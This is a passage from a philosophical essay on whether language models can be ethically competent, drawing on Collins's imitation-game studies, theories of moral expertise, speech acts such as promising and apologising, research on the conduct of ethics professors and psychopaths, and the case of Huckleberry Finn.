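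A pretender can also know a moral outlook without sharing it. An atheist in Wrocław who, posing as a Catholic, explains convincingly why he gives something up for Lent has understood a Catholic's reason, but it is not a reason for him. Passing shows that he can say what a Catholic would say, but not what he thinks is right or what he does in Lent.

### When blind people failed to pass

Arsal and colleagues studied blindness again with a design better suited to psychological measurement. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a road at traffic lights and to think aloud. Seven of the blind speakers had been blind from birth and the eighth from the age of three, though most had some remaining sight. Each speaker did the task once as themselves and once posing as a member of the other group, which gave 32 descriptions. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted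 people who had little contact with the blind, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get about safely.

In the original game, a judge asks her own question and compares two answers. Here the researchers set a single question, and judges saw one description at a time and said whether it was genuine, without being able to ask follow-up questions. Every judge assessed all 32 descriptions, so blind judges also had to spot blind people posing as sighted, which they never did in the original game.

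Arsal and colleagues measured how well judges could tell the difference with a statistic called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". Counting correct answers can mislead, because a judge who calls everything genuine will be right about every genuine description without having detected anything. Sensitivity corrects for this by using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of genuine descriptions that the judge calls genuine, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of faked ones that the judge calls genuine. A function called z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, and the difference is the sensitivity:

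d′ = z(H) − z(F)

If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero and the judge does no better than chance. A judge who calls 68% of the genuine descriptions and 32% of the faked ones genuine has a d′ of about 0.94 and is right 68% of the time. A judge with a d′ of 0.67 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 63% of the time. Arsal and colleagues estimated d′ with a statistical model that also allowed for differences among judges and among descriptions.

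| Judges | d′ for sighted people posing as blind | d′ for blind people posing as sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.937 | 0.244 |
| Sighted | 0.441 | 0.668 |
| Sighted mobility specialists | 0.678 | 0.398 |

The first column fits the theory, since blind judges identified sighted pretenders significantly better than ordinary sighted judges did. But the pretenders were easy to identify because their descriptions averaged 184 words, while the genuine ones averaged 338. The specialists had worked with blind people for 13 years on average. They scored higher than other sighted judges, but the difference was not significant, and with only 39 specialists it remains unclear whether the experience helped.

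In the second column, sighted judges did reliably better than chance at identifying blind people posing as sighted, which is surprising because they should have had to guess. Only the blind judges failed to do reliably better than chance. Length can't explain the sighted judges' success this time, because the genuine and faked descriptions were both short, at 85 and 77 words. Some of the faked ones were vague, such as one blind speaker's claim to be "watching people in cars and different things".

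Arsal and colleagues suggest that Dreyfus may have been right about the body, because sighted people can close their eyes to get some idea of blindness, but people blind from birth cannot find out what seeing is like. If this gave sighted people an advantage, sighted pretenders should have been harder to catch than blind ones. In their results, however, members caught the sighted pretenders more easily (0.937) than the blind ones (0.668), although the margins of error overlap.

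It is hard to argue that the new design mainly hurt the blind speakers. A defender of the strong interactional hypothesis could object that the speakers had to deliver a monologue instead of answering questions, and that judges who read 16 descriptions in a row may have learned what to look for. But the design also kept judges from asking questions, and Arsal and colleagues expect judges to catch more pretenders in the original game, where they can choose their questions and follow up a doubtful answer.

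The topic offers a better defence of the hypothesis. Sighted people hardly ever explain to one another how they cross a road, so a blind person could spend a lifetime in their company and never hear it described. That is believable, but Collins explained the 86% pass rate by saying that blind people are immersed in sighted talk all their lives. If that immersion fails whenever a topic hasn't come up, it teaches people what others have said and helps less with anything else. Collins later decided to exclude people who have been unable to take part in a practice since birth. This would also protect the hypothesis, since it rules out seven of the eight blind speakers, but it gives up the kind of case that made the hypothesis interesting.

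The experiment had only eight speakers and one task, so it does not refute a conjecture about the most anyone could learn from talk. It also treated the two groups slightly differently, because the blind speakers described their own experience first and the sighted speakers pretended first. But it is decent evidence that a lifetime of conversation with sighted people does not enable a blind person to pass as sighted on every ordinary subject, and it suggests that the earlier result is less general than Collins thought.

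### What a pass leaves open

Before the nine physicists saw Collins's answers, the researchers edited the exchange to remove obvious signs of style. They also banned mathematics and personal questions, such as who had supervised his doctorate and what the supervisor wore, so the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. These precautions make sense for a test of whether Collins understood the physics, since his lack of a physics supervisor was never in dispute. But he passed a narrower test than the strong interactional hypothesis describes. The hypothesis covers any test made of language alone, and physicists use language to discuss equations and gossip about their supervisors.

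Passing also depends on the judge and on the group's real members. Segersven and Henttonen point out that a low identification ratio can mean either a skilful pretender or a poor judge, and the ratio alone can't show which. If the members differ widely, almost any sensible answer will sound like one of theirs. Evans and colleagues expected this to help men and women pose as each other, and in one series of games they had some players work in teams of two or three. Interrogators could then discard weak questions, and members had to agree on an answer, which removed some of their oddities. Pretenders of both sexes did worse against the teams. The pretenders who answered online always worked alone, so their apparent understanding of the other sex fell because the other players were working in teams.

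The test also becomes easier to pass with fewer games if researchers count a result no different from chance as a pass. In *Who are you?*, interrogators picked the right person in 17 games out of 30, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But the margin of error runs from 39% to 73%, so the interrogators may have been quite good at picking the right person.

Collins and Evans don't require a pass, partly because most of their results are about groups. A pass rate of 61% in Cardiff doesn't show which students understand Christianity. They suggest that people who claim the expertise should instead imagine an ideal game, restricted to the substance of the field and with every trace of their own background removed, and ask whether they could pass it. Usually the answer will be no, and then they should ask which questions they would fail and whether those gaps undermine what they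 want to say. This is good advice for a sociologist, but it relies on people knowing where their understanding fails, and in 2015 Collins was sure that it was the physicists who had got the question about underground detectors wrong.

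## Whether morality is an expertise that everyone has, and what taking part in it consists in

Collins could test his grasp of gravitational-wave physics because he was an outsider to it. It would be hard to find someone who knows moral life only from talk, because nearly everyone makes promises, judges other people and has to answer for what they have done. Before we can say what a language model might be missing, we have to say what sort of skill morality is and what people do when they practise it.

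### A skill like the native language

Watson, on The Brains Blog, counts both basic moral principles and one's native language as ubiquitous expertise. Children pick up both from the people around them, long before they can state a rule. A fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing any grammar, and most people can tell that a remark was cruel even if they would struggle to define cruelty.

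In *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) used Collins and Evans's theory to build an argument on this likeness. They argue that moral judgement is part of so many everyday activities that a large proportion of people must have the tacit knowledge it requires. They see this expertise as the ability to work out what to do with what one knows about a moral issue, rather than a stock of moral facts, so two people can exercise it and reach opposite verdicts. Priaulx and colleagues add that some people are better at it than others.

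The sociologist Nathan Emmerich requires less of the ordinary moral expert. Emmerich (2018), *Elective Modernism and the Politics of (Bio)Ethical Expertise*, describes the expertise as an ability to navigate the moral order of one's own society with ease. It includes etiquette and professional norms, because he thinks no principled line separates these from morality proper. It is mostly unreflective, so people can have it without being able to justify themselves to a philosopher. Bad people have it too, including the psychopath as philosophers describe him, who understands the moral order perfectly well but feels no motivation to act on that understanding.

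The comparison with language fails because a whole society can be wrong about slavery, while the native speakers of a language can't all be wrong about its grammar, since their usage is what makes a sentence grammatical. Emmerich avoids this difficulty by making no claim about whether people who have the skill are good. The skill he attributes to everyone therefore falls well short of ethical competence, which includes acting on moral reasons. Priaulx and colleagues can't avoid the difficulty so easily, because they want to say that some people judge better than others, but the theory they borrow measures only fluency.

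Priaulx and colleagues also argued in a footnote that speech must be full of tacit knowledge, because otherwise robots would already talk fluently and Google Translate would work perfectly. Machines now talk fluently, so either text conveys a good deal of tacit knowledge or fluent speech needs less of it than they supposed. In both cases, the comparison of morality to a native language is no longer a reason to think that a language model can't learn morality.

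### What moral philosophers are experts in

Most moral philosophers say that they are not moral experts. Priaulx and colleagues mainly target David Archard's argument for this view. Archard argues that experts have knowledge other people lack, but philosophers build their theories on common-sense morality, which everybody already knows, so they are not moral experts. Christopher Cowley makes a similar point about euthanasia, arguing that the main arguments are available to everyone and that a philosopher who ranks one above another is relying on intuition like anyone else. Peter Singer disagrees. He thinks it would be surprising if people who are trained in argument and can spend their working days thinking about moral questions did not usually reach sounder conclusions. Bernward Gesang calls philosophers "semi-experts", because a well-founded judgement also needs moral intuitions, and laypeople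 have those too.

Priaulx and colleagues accept Archard's premise that philosophers and laypeople share the basic knowledge, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that both can be experts. Archard had dismissed this option quickly, remarking that people who say "we are all experts now" are usually being ironic. Priaulx and colleagues think he assumed that expertise must be exclusive and that it would entitle philosophers to tell everyone else what is right. Almost nobody claims that entitlement, and the one writer they found who does, John-Stewart Gordon, admits that he offers no specific argument for it.

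Philosophers know things that others don't, such as which journal articles to take seriously, how to present a new argument at a conference, and which familiar objection is coming. Priaulx and colleagues count this as expertise in moral philosophy and distinguish it from the skill of sitting on an ethics committee. People acquire that skill by sitting on one, and a nurse may have as much of it as a professor. So a moral philosopher can be a moral expert, but not because they are a philosopher. The philosopher's special contribution to a committee is technical, such as checking whether a line of reasoning is consistent or showing where a theory leads.

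Emmerich distinguishes morality, in which everyone is an expert, from ethics, an academic discipline with experts of its own. He had introduced this approach to bioethics in *A Sociological Analysis of Ethical Expertise* (2015). The contributory experts in academic ethics are, roughly, the people who can write articles fit for its journals, and some outsiders can follow and discuss that work without adding to it. Bioethicists also need interactional expertise in medicine to comment on it sensibly, and he thinks they start with some because everyone has been a patient. Others are less sure that academic ethics gives its members any advantage at the bedside, and Hardman and Hutchinson, in *Against ethical experts* (2021), question the advantage that people claim for clinical ethics consultants.

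A language model that wrote a publishable article on euthanasia would meet Emmerich's rough test for contributory expertise in academic ethics, since the discipline consists largely of texts. But it would still be unclear whether the model could competently take part in a family argument about a dying grandmother.

### Whether a common ability deserves the name

A reviewer in American Scientist (2008) complained that Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* confuses expertise with commonplace abilities. If everything that takes skill and tacit knowledge is an expertise, the reviewer argued, the word no longer distinguishes people with recognised credentials or unusual mastery. The reviewer found it strange that Collins and Evans's experiments treated even ordinary colour vision as a contributory expertise.

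Collins answers that rarity doesn't decide whether a skill is an expertise, as he also says of fluent English in France. He treats rarity as one of three dimensions, along with how accomplished a person is and how much contact they have had with the community's tacit knowledge. Ordinary driving is more common than racing, but people can be good or bad at either. Collins says he can just about imagine a society that taught gravitational-wave physics from the cradle, where it would be as ordinary as talking.

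This is a good answer to the complaint about common abilities, because a skill is still a skill when everyone has it. It doesn't answer a different worry of Archard's. People call someone an expert partly to decide whom to believe, and if two ordinary adults are both moral experts, their expertise gives neither a reason to defer to the other. But the idea is still useful where somebody might lack the skill, as a small child does and a machine may. It is also useful politically. Emmerich quotes a critic who asks why anyone should listen to a public that has neither scientific nor ethical expertise. If Emmerich is right, people should listen because the public does have moral expertise.

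### Four candidates for the practice

If moral expertise is so widespread, we should be able to name the practice that its holders take part in. Even in science, it is hard to say who takes part. The *American Scientist* reviewer asked whether the contributors to a discovery include the technicians who calibrate the instruments, the lawyers who help with the patents, and the critics who force the authors to change their claims. In ethics, there are at least four plausible answers to what the practice is, and they differ in how much of it is talk.

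People take part in morality by acting well, but also by acting badly. A man who cheats his business partner is still taking part, whether or not he talks well about honesty, just as a tennis player who loses every match is still playing tennis. Much of acting well involves no words, such as returning a wallet, getting up in the night for a sick child, or leaving a tempting email unopened. Some of it is speech, such as telling the truth when a lie would be easier, and some of it is staying silent.

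Judging particular cases fits Priaulx and colleagues' definition, but it is nearly all talk or thought, so it is a poor way to separate people who practise from people who only talk. Interactional expertise already includes sound judgement, and Collins observed that even committees making technical decisions about physics do so by talking, without calculations or experiments. Most people also judge situations they have never been in. Collins and Evans suggest that men and women manage to live together because each understands, through conversation, a good deal about experiences they can't have, an ability they call "ubiquitous interactional expertise". If judging is the contributory practice of ethics, then a fluent talker with good judgement already has everything needed to take part in it.

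Something does seem to be missing, though, when the person judging will not have to act. A committee member may recommend turning off a ventilator, but somebody else turns it off. In our own lives, the hard part is often noticing that there is anything to judge when we are in a hurry and it is against our interest to notice. It is uncertain how much talking about moral questions helps us notice them.

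People also hold one another to account by blaming, making excuses, apologising and forgiving. Nearly all of this happens in words, although a friend can blame someone by no longer ringing. The words have their effect because of the positions of the people who exchange them. *Can We Talk?*, an article about moral disagreement in polarised politics, describes how people who hear a moral concern as an attack on their group's standing resist the facts to avoid shame and blame. Blame can affect people in this way only if they have standing to lose.

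Changing a community's norms is also largely done by talking. AIDS activists, for example, argued researchers into changing the rules for drug trials. But if people began to call a custom cruel and kept following it, only their vocabulary would have changed, so somebody also has to stop following it or refuse to cooperate with it. A language model could plausibly have some influence on norms, since many people read what it writes and may pick up its phrases. But influence alone doesn't amount to taking part, since a novel can change what its readers regard as cruel, yet only the novelist took part in the argument.

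Holding people to account is the best candidate of the four for what makes someone a participant. It includes both good and bad people, while acting well would exclude the bad. Ordinary people also do it every day, whereas few of them ever change a norm. It also explains what the person at the ventilator has that the committee member lacks or has less of. On this view, the contributory practice of ethics is acting as someone who has to answer for what they do. Since people mostly answer for their actions by talking, the line between talk and practice is much less clear in ethics than in tennis.

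### Acts that people perform in words

Some moral acts can be performed by talking, whereas a tennis player can't return a serve by describing one. A woman who tells her neighbour "I promise to feed the cat" has, in ordinary circumstances, made a promise. Saying "I'm sorry" to the person one has hurt can be an apology, and a few sentences to a widow can console her. Philosophers call these speech acts. If they make up a large part of moral practice, then someone who can talk fluently with others about moral matters is already doing some of what Collins and Evans would call practice, and the gap between interactional and contributory expertise narrows. Emmerich's account supports this view, since he insists that talk is an indispensable part of any practice, including science. If this is right, a chatbot that comforts a grieving user is practising ethics, not just discussing it.

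The usual reply is that saying the words is not enough, because the speaker must also be in the right position. An actor who says "I promise" on stage has promised nothing, and a passer-by can't forgive a debt that you owe to your sister. For many moral speech acts, being in the right position means being someone whom others can blame or place under an obligation. The four acts differ a good deal in this respect.

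Consoling demands the least of the speaker, because it succeeds if the other person feels better. A chatbot can make someone feel better, but so can a recording of a hymn, and no one thinks the recording takes part in anyone's moral life. Some consolation depends on believing that another person has given up time or has known a similar grief, and it may wear off when the mourner remembers she is typing to a machine.

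A promise has to bind whoever makes it. If an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund and the money doesn't arrive, the customer will complain to the airline, which may well owe the money, and won't think the chatbot has behaved dishonourably. The chatbot has passed on a commitment that somebody else has to keep, much as a receptionist does. But the receptionist can also promise on her own account to chase the matter up, and feel bad if she forgets. A model with access to a calendar might chase things up very reliably. That would make it dependable, which is most of what people want from a promise, but it wouldn't show that the model had put itself under an obligation.

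Apologising means acknowledging a past wrong and accepting responsibility for it. A chatbot that apologises for a mistake may repeat it in its next conversation, with no record of having apologised. Better memory would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the model or its developer was responsible for the mistake. Forgiveness is even more demanding, since only someone who has suffered a wrong can forgive it. A model could tell a user that he deserves forgiveness, but it could forgive him only if he were able to wrong it.

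An opponent can object that people gain the standing to make promises before they have fully earned it. Parents accept promises from four-year-olds who have little idea of being bound by them, and children learn to promise partly because adults treat them as though they understood. This fits Collins's view that people become experts by joining a community. On this view, a model might be able to promise if enough people held it to its word. The objection has some force, but treating children this way works because they come to care when they let people down, and it is disputed whether anything comparable would happen in a model.

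### Whether a model can even assert something

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts with a humbler act than promising. He argues that language models can't make assertions. He uses the word in a technical sense, for speech that passes on knowledge directly, as part of a joint inquiry, by the speaker's giving his or her word. His argument runs as follows:

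1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

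The idea of cooperation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who saw conversation as a joint activity in which each party tries to say what is relevant, informative, true and clear. Almotahari coined the term "discursive respect", adapting it from Stephen Darwall's work on respect. A speaker has discursive respect if they are disposed to give the other person's purpose in the conversation its proper weight and to speak accordingly.

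Almotahari is answering philosophers such as Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who point out that passengers get the same information from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it. They ask why, if the employee asserts that the flight is late, the computer doesn't assert it too. Almotahari agrees that people can learn from the computer, but they can also learn the time from a clock without the clock giving its word.

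Almotahari's argument depends mostly on its second premise, and his main defence of it is indirect. In a joint project that depends on cooperation, someone who receives respect and gives none back is free-riding. So if models had discursive respect for their users, users would owe them the same. But users don't seem to owe them this. You owe a colleague an explanation if you walk off while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still answering. He suggests this is because a slight can make a person feel small, and a model is not vulnerable to that kind of harm. Some users do feel they ought to be polite to chatbots, and he compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game even though they know it isn't real.

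The browser tab example is persuasive about what users owe, but less so about what models can do. If no rudeness could hurt a woman who always took the trouble to tell people what they needed to know, we might owe her no apology for hanging up on her. But it would be very odd to conclude that she had never asserted anything. Almotahari could answer that she still has some other sort of dignity, but then vulnerability to slights would not be what matters, and he would need to say what does. He offers vulnerability to slights as only one possibility among many.

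He also argues more directly that models produce falsehoods because their training rewards plausible continuations whether or not they are true. That describes pretraining, but developers now also reward correct answers in post-training, at least where they can check them, so it is no longer fair to describe the whole process as indifferent to truth. Such rewards may or may not produce anything like concern for the listener.

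His last step would do more damage to the case for ethical competence. Following Michael Dummett, he argues that someone who can only sort final chess positions into wins and losses doesn't understand winning, because they also have to know that players are trying to win. Similarly, understanding truth means knowing how to use it in deciding what to assert. An injured violinist may still know how to play a sonata, because only the injury prevents her from playing it. He thinks a model has no such impediment to remove and would need something added, a vulnerability that obliges others to respect it. So he doubts that models grasp what it is for an English sentence to be true, and asks how they could then know what one means. If that were right, a model could not understand a moral reason either. But this step inherits the weakness of the second premise, and he presents it as a challenge that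 others might meet.

Almotahari had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 in mind. Later models are far more capable, but that doesn't answer his objection, which is that models lack the capacity to suffer a certain harm. He doesn't discuss promises or apologies, but his argument extends to them naturally, because a speaker that can't give its word about how things are presumably can't give its word about what it will do. Even if he is wrong about assertion, there is still reason to doubt that models can make promises, since a model might be able to assert that a shop closes at six and still be unable to commit itself to anything.

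Human interactional experts are answerable to other people. A priest who has never married can promise a couple that he will keep their secrets, and they can blame him if he doesn't. The physicists Collins studied could have accused him of breaking a confidence. Everyone who has passed for a member of another group in an imitation game was already answerable to others, so the games can't show whether fluent talk would be enough for a speaker who wasn't answerable to anyone.

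## Moral talk, moral judgement and moral conduct in people

People who are accountable for their actions are not all equally good at ethics, and someone may be good at one part of it and poor at another. A man who cheats on his taxes can give better advice about honesty than someone who never cheats. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi reports that the philosopher Julia Driver distinguishes people who are especially good at reaching correct moral judgements, people who act better than most, and people who have more insight into the nature of morality. Cholbi compares this variety to expertise in a language, where a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet are all experts but may lack one another's skills. So morality need not be a single skill, even if it resembles a native language.

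### Knowing what is right and doing it

In his essay for the Cosmos Institute, Lazar argues that analytical and practical competence can each occur without the other. People may understand moral reasons without being disposed to act on them, or be very bad at understanding reasons and still be intuitively inclined to do the right thing. Lazar adds that moral reasoning can sometimes be "one thought too many". Bernard Williams used the phrase about a man who, before saving his drowning wife, considers whether morality permits him to prefer her to a stranger.

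Philosophers who write about moral experts draw a parallel distinction. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, describe an epistemic authority as someone who knows or understands more about moral matters than most people and gives better guidance on them, and a skilled agent as someone who behaves better than most.

The typical epistemic authority is a moral philosopher or a hospital's ethics consultant. Schaefer and Savulescu, whose account Bina and colleagues discuss, list the abilities of a reliable moral judge. These include reasoning consistently, getting the facts right, understanding other people's situations and avoiding bias, but not acting on one's conclusions. Schaefer and Savulescu say they don't think philosophical training makes anyone a better person.

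The idea of the skilled agent comes from philosophers who think of virtue as a practical skill, like skiing. Hubert Dreyfus, who argued with Collins about the body, developed one version with his brother Stuart. In their account, a child starts with a rule, such as never lying, and then learns to make an exception when the truth might seriously hurt someone. With enough practice, she responds to familiar situations without deliberating and may be unable to say why she acts as she does.

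Some philosophers, including Julia Annas, hold that a moral expert must both act well and be able to explain why. Bina and colleagues think this standard is too demanding. They argue that communities need people who can explain hard cases and people whose conduct others can imitate, and that few people are good at both. Their view is sensible if we are choosing whom to consult, but giving good advice is not enough for ethical competence.

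### Whether ethics professors behave better

Lazar remarks that people who want to behave more ethically don't usually see a doctorate in moral philosophy as the most direct route. Aristotle was more hopeful and said that the aim of studying ethics was "to become good". If understanding moral reasons made people act on them, ethics professors should behave at least a little better than their colleagues.

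Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) looked for such a difference in a series of studies, which they bring together in *The Behavior of Ethicists*. They compared ethicists (philosophy professors who specialise in ethics) with other philosophers and often with professors in other subjects. They looked up voting records and unpaid conference fees. At conferences they counted slammed doors, abandoned cups and people talking during lectures. They also sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates, to see who replied.

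Most of these comparisons showed no clear difference. Ethicists voted as often as the others, about 1.1 times a year, and audiences at ethics sessions left behind as many cups. In academic libraries, ethics books were more likely to be missing than other philosophy books (8.5% of those off the shelf, compared with 5.7%), but nobody knows whether ethicists took them. When Schwitzgebel and Rust asked people at a philosophy conference in 2007, only 35% thought that ethicists behaved better than other philosophers, while 46% thought they behaved about the same and 19% thought they behaved worse.

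In 2009 the two researchers also sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states and received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) explain in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* that they asked about moral opinions before behaviour. The online version had no back button, so respondents couldn't go back and adjust their principles to suit their habits. The table compares some of the respondents' opinions with their behaviour. The figures for email replies come from the more than 3,000 test messages, and the rest are self-reported.

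| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think not being a registered organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Are registered organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Think regularly giving blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
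| Think not answering students' emails is bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Replied to a test email | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists had stricter opinions than professors in other subjects about eating meat and donating organs and blood, but their conduct differed much less. The results on charity were mixed. Of the ethicists, 66% said they had given at least 3% of their income, compared with 42% of other philosophers and 63% of other professors. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half the recipients a $10 donation to charity for returning the questionnaire, the offer made ethicists no more likely to reply, although it had some effect on other philosophers.

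Self-reports are also a poor guide to conduct. Of 122 professors who said they answered every student's email and who had received all three test messages, only 31% had answered all three. Some respondents later explained that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised.

Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of their measures, giving each equal weight. By the researchers' standards, ethicists behaved wrongly 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%. Simply pooling all the observations suggests that the true difference is probably no more than a percentage point or two either way. This is good evidence against a large effect on the kind of conduct they measured, which was mostly minor and easy to count. They note that they didn't examine whether ethicists speak more gently to their children or are better at resisting a false ideology.

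Ethicists didn't follow their own principles more closely either. Schwitzgebel and Rust measured the correlation between professors' opinions and their conduct, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The overall correlation was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for professors in other subjects. Ethicists were the most consistent group on voting and the least consistent on charity.

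The main finding has held up in other countries. Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists had stricter opinions and reported acting on them. So moral argument may sometimes change what people do, unless people who had already given up meat were more likely to go into ethics.

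Schwitzgebel and Rust consider several explanations. Reflection might have no effect on opinions or conduct, it might mainly help people justify what they were going to do anyway, or it might lead to moral discoveries that people then fail to act on. The American figures on meat fit the last explanation fairly well, but only if the ethicists' strict opinion about meat is correct. Bina and colleagues also cite experiments by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which philosophers' moral judgements were as easily biased as other people's by factors such as how a question was framed.

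An ordinary ethics professor is nevertheless an ethically competent person. She explains moral reasons better than most people, may or may not judge cases better, and behaves about as well as her colleagues in chemistry, without the improvement in conduct that Aristotle hoped for. The studies therefore show that extra skill with moral reasons need not make people behave better, but they do not show that someone could have the skill and no inclination to act on it.

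### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Philosophers often imagine the psychopath as that kind of person. In psychology, psychopathy is a matter of degree, and its signs include callousness, lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much real psychopaths know about right and wrong.

Much of the argument concerns a task, first used with children, that tests whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that children as young as three will say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small study, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths didn't reliably make this distinction. One explanation is that they lack empathy, so they don't see a victim's suffering as a reason, independent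 of any rules, not to hurt someone.

But the psychopaths in Blair's study tended to say that nothing was acceptable, whoever allowed it. This mistake is surprising because, if they couldn't see what was specially wrong with hitting, we might expect them to say that it was fine with the teacher's permission. They were prisoners, and may have condemned everything to impress the researcher.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore used a forced-choice version of the task to discourage strategic answers. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and found that a prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. Some components of psychopathy helped to explain performance, as did other factors such as IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths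 cannot know what is morally wrong, which leaves open the possibility that their moral knowledge is impaired in some respects.

Other studies suggest where an impairment might lie. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) compared 20 psychopaths with 25 other people and found that the psychopaths were more willing to excuse someone who had harmed another person by accident. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* studied members of the public, not prisoners. Those who scored high on psychopathy were more likely to say that they had threatened or bullied people, or taken money by force. The paper argues that standard moral dilemmas test abstract principles and therefore miss a difficulty with acts that frighten or distress people.

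A person might also know what others condemn without condemning it himself. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study in which some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what they thought society would accept. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

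Psychopathic offenders can probably sort familiar wrongs about as well as other prisoners, but they may do worse when the wrongness of an act depends on how it feels to the victim. That would give them at least part of analytical competence, but these findings don't support the philosophers' picture of someone with perfect moral knowledge and no motivation. They lack practical competence, so we wouldn't call them ethically competent even if they did well on every written test.

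### Good conduct with bad reasons

Bina and colleagues borrow an opposite case from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Julie is honest, caring and kind, and she does the right thing because she responds to whatever makes it right. When someone asks her to explain, she may shrug and say "it's just the right thing to do". Sliwa thinks Julie still has deep moral understanding, though philosophers who require an explanation would deny it. Either way, it would be pedantic to call her ethically incompetent, because she judges and acts well and is only bad at talking about it.

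Julie's silence matters more when people disagree, because someone with thoroughly bad habits could shrug just as she does. Bina and colleagues point out that a person who meets the accepted standards of their community may look like a moral expert there, while outsiders or later generations see that some of those standards were harmful.

Huckleberry Finn grew up with bad moral standards. In Mark Twain's novel, he travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes he is wronging Jim's owner by helping Jim escape, so he sets off in a canoe to turn him in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, Huck says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board. Afterwards, Huck feels that he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

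Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), described Huck's dilemma as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Every reason Huck can state is a reason to turn Jim in, and he has only his feelings against it. Bennett thought it fortunate that Huck acted on his feelings, and he valued sympathy as a check on bad principles. But he didn't regard sympathy as a moral judgement, so on his account Huck does the right thing against his own moral judgement.

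Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). While they travel together, Huck hears about Jim's hopes and fears and comes to see him as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. Handing Jim over would be wrong because Jim is a person. Arpaly therefore thinks that Huck acts for a moral reason without knowing that it is one, and that he deserves praise for it.

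We could choose between these readings by asking whether Huck would do the same for a stranger. Later in the novel he invents a steamboat accident, and when a woman asks whether anybody was hurt, he says no, although in his story the accident killed a black man. He is pretending to be someone else, so he may only be saying what he thinks she expects. If he means it, he has learned to see Jim as a person but has hardly extended that view to other black people.

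Huck treats Jim well, but we would hesitate to call him ethically competent. He would give terrible advice to another boy in his position, and next time he might obey his conscience and turn Jim in. He would also do badly in a test conducted only in language. If a judge asked him whether it was right to help a runaway, he would give the slaveholders' answer, because he grew up with their moral talk. Jim's company improved his conduct, and much of that company was also talk.

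### The possible combinations

These cases help specify what "something between" competence and fluent talk could mean. If a model is an interactional expert in moral life, it is in the same position as the psychopath philosophers imagine, except that the psychopath is sure to act badly, while separate evidence is needed to know how the model acts. If a model judges well only after someone points out what matters, it has only part of the ability to judge. The table treats giving reasons and judging cases as two parts of analytical competence because Julie has one without the other.

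| Person | Gives good reasons | Judges cases well | Acts well | Ethically competent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who only repeats stock answers | On familiar questions | No | Not reliably | No |
| Ethics professor | Better than most | Yes, perhaps no better than others | About as well as other professors | Yes |
| Psychopath as philosophers imagine him | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Psychopathic offender | Unclear | In part | No | No |
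| Julie | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huckleberry Finn | No | Not in the verdicts he states | Yes, towards Jim | In part |

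## Moral testimony: whether ethics can be learned from other people's words

Huckleberry Finn believed what adults told him about slavery, and they were wrong. But even if they had been right about everything, it would be odd for a grown man to hold all his moral opinions on their word alone. Taking someone's word isn't odd in general. Nobody thinks less of a traveller for believing a stranger who says the next train leaves at 9:14.

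Moral testimony is another person's word that something is right or wrong. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks whether someone unsure about eating meat may simply ask a friend and believe the answer. Nobody objects to trusting the friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems important to make up one's own mind on the moral question. Watson and Guidry-Grimes (2018), in *Moral Expertise*, find a similar contrast in hospitals, where a doctor who consults a kidney specialist is prudent, but many people think it scandalous for her to consult a moral expert.

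Moral testimony pessimism is the view that there is something wrong with relying on another person's word alone for moral beliefs that isn't wrong with relying on it for ordinary factual ones. If pessimists are right, this seems to be a problem for language models, because nearly everything they have learned about ethics came from other people's words.

### Google Morals

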